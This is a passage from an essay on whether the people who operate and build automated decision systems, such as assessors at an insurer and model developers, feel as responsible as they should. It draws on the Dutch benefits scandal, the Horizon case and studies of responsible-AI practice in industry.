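| Overnight | The developer retrains the model on the day's decisions | Unclear, as the assessor may not know about it |

A questionnaire at five o'clock would combine all of this into one number. Longo suggests that an interface should show operators their current role, with a message such as "you are now acting as gatekeeper". This would help at the insurer, where the role changes a few times a day. It would help less with systems that continually shift tasks between person and machine based on estimates of the operator's mental state, which some researchers derive from brain activity and heart rate. Longo warns that operators may not understand why a task has shifted.

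The overnight retraining has a precedent in the Dutch system, whose model kept adjusting according to which flagged applications officials judged to be correct. An official who wrongly labelled one family as fraudulent could therefore make the model slightly more likely to flag similar families. The official contributed to those later cases, but could hardly have felt responsible for them without knowing how the model learned.

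### One banner, many kinds of people

Two people with the same responsibility may react differently to the same design. Horizon showed false shortfalls to both Skirrow and Butoy, but only Skirrow is on record as feeling guilty. A banner might raise a conscientious assessor's rating of their own responsibility from 6 to 7 and leave a careless colleague's at 2. If both ratings should be 5, the banner has made the conscientious assessor less accurate and hasn't helped the careless one.

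The insurer could send stern messages to careless assessors and consoling ones to anxious assessors, but it would then have to monitor their states of mind. Longo warns that employers may collect such data to prevent fatigue and later use it to rank staff. Longo also warns that systems trained on typical users may misread neurodivergent people. An assessor whose face or pulse was unusual might receive stern messages they didn't need.

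Feeling responsible also changes what people do, and so changes what they are responsible for. Suppose a developer who feels responsible to degree 6 investigates the model's errors and learns that it fails people over 80. If the developer then does nothing, that knowledge makes them more blameworthy, so their warranted responsibility may also be 6. Another developer, who feels responsible only to degree 2, never investigates. If this developer had no reason to suspect a problem, their warranted responsibility might be only 2. Both would satisfy a requirement that feelings match responsibility, but people over 80 would be better off with the first developer, who might act on what they learned.

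The second developer would have no excuse if there were obvious hints of a problem, just as John had none for ignoring the sign above the button. But when there are no such hints, requiring people to feel accurately responsible doesn't make anyone look for problems.

### Who writes the requirement, and who gains from it

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In several workshops, product managers and user researchers were frustrated when they tried to set design requirements for testing whether AI is fair. They often underestimated the resources they needed and the technical limits. More than 100 of the studies reported that existing guidelines and tools were too abstract or too general for the work at hand.

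Fairness, unlike felt responsibility, already has agreed formulas and free software to calculate them. Even so, Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many practitioners ran every available measure without understanding what the measures meant. Practitioners in a busy company would probably understand a new scale for felt responsibility no better.

Companies also tend to consult users late and indirectly, after settling a product's main features. An assessor in Leeds could tell the engineer that 20 seconds is not enough. But if the engineer asks only after the manager has set the target, the remaining options are mostly banners and prompts.

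Some of the people who write requirements gain when users accept the blame. Sattlegger and colleagues discuss *agency laundering*, a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham for using an automated process to distance oneself from a questionable decision and avoid accounting for it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' suggestion that companies may strategically create the problem of many hands. In the Dutch case, the social affairs ministry pressed the tax authorities to fund their enforcement work from the repayments and fines they collected. An organisation in that position has a financial reason not to give officials the time and information they need to clear a family.

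A bad result doesn't require such a motive, since an honest engineer with a small budget would also choose the banner if the wording allowed it. But the company might have one, which is a good reason for someone outside it to test whether it has complied.

### Could the insurer leave feelings out?

The insurer might reply that it never needed to specify feelings. Food safety rules prevent a great deal of illness by requiring cooks to wash their hands, without requiring them to care about their customers. Similarly, if assessors have time, information and authority, and the developer receives reports of errors, most of the harm may disappear regardless of what anyone feels. Testers can check requirements like these, so even rough ones may protect claimants better than a perfect requirement that nobody can check. The insurer would also avoid manipulating its staff or prying into their minds.

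People may feel appropriately responsible even without a requirement that they do. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with several options felt more responsible than people with one, and the students Douer and Meyer studied felt more responsible when they had more influence. If the Leeds assessors got ten minutes per claim, they would probably feel more like their colleagues in York.

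Much of the evidence from industry also supports this reply. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI has clearly grown since about 2023, but more than 120 of their studies reported that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. The people who do it describe short deadlines, too few staff and burnout. They already feel responsible but lack time and authority, so feeling more responsible would only make their position worse.

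The reply works less well for people who have control but don't think the problem is theirs. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people who developed AI at five companies. All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not take it into account. Most took some steps to prevent harm, but they ultimately passed the main responsibility to the users, who were supposed to judge the system's output critically. Yet they saw little reason for users to know how the system worked. One, whose company supplied software to paper mills, said of the workers that "we don't feel that they really need to know".

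Unlike the paper mill's workers, these developers could change the design, but control alone did not make them accept the main responsibility. Six interviews from 2019 can't show how common this attitude was, let alone how common it is now, and the researchers did not measure feelings. Still, having control and information does not guarantee that people will use them well. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment had full control of a dial and could easily work out what it did, but they mostly chose settings that led to cheating.

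One of the six interviews suggests that the right kind of information may help people feel appropriately responsible. The developer of a healthcare system took responsibility more personally than the others, because they felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Another developer admitted they had not really spoken to the users. A monthly report that described actual families might therefore help more than a table of error rates, although this is a guess based on one person's interview.

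The insurer could also rely on a rule instead of motivation. If the developer must respond to every reported error within 30 days, with a correction or a reason for not making one, an indifferent developer will respond to keep the job. Rules like this work when someone can list a person's duties in advance. That is possible for most of an assessor's duties, such as opening the file, reading the surgeon's letter and rejecting the refusal. A developer's duties are harder to list because they include looking for harms nobody has thought of yet.

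Suppose the insurer refuses 100 valid claims in a month because of the model, and only one family in five appeals. If every appeal succeeds, the error report will list 20 cases. A developer who only wants to comply will deal with those 20, while one who feels responsible for the families may also wonder about people who were too ill or tired to appeal, and may check a random sample of refusals. The insurer can add random checks to its requirement once someone has cared enough to think of them.

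The insurer can still ask people how responsible they feel without requiring a particular answer. Assessors would have less reason to write what the company wants if the survey were anonymous and had no pass mark. If the assessors answered 6 and the developers 1, the insurer could not tell from the numbers who was wrong, but it would have a reason to find out what the developers know about the refusals and how long the assessors have to read the files.
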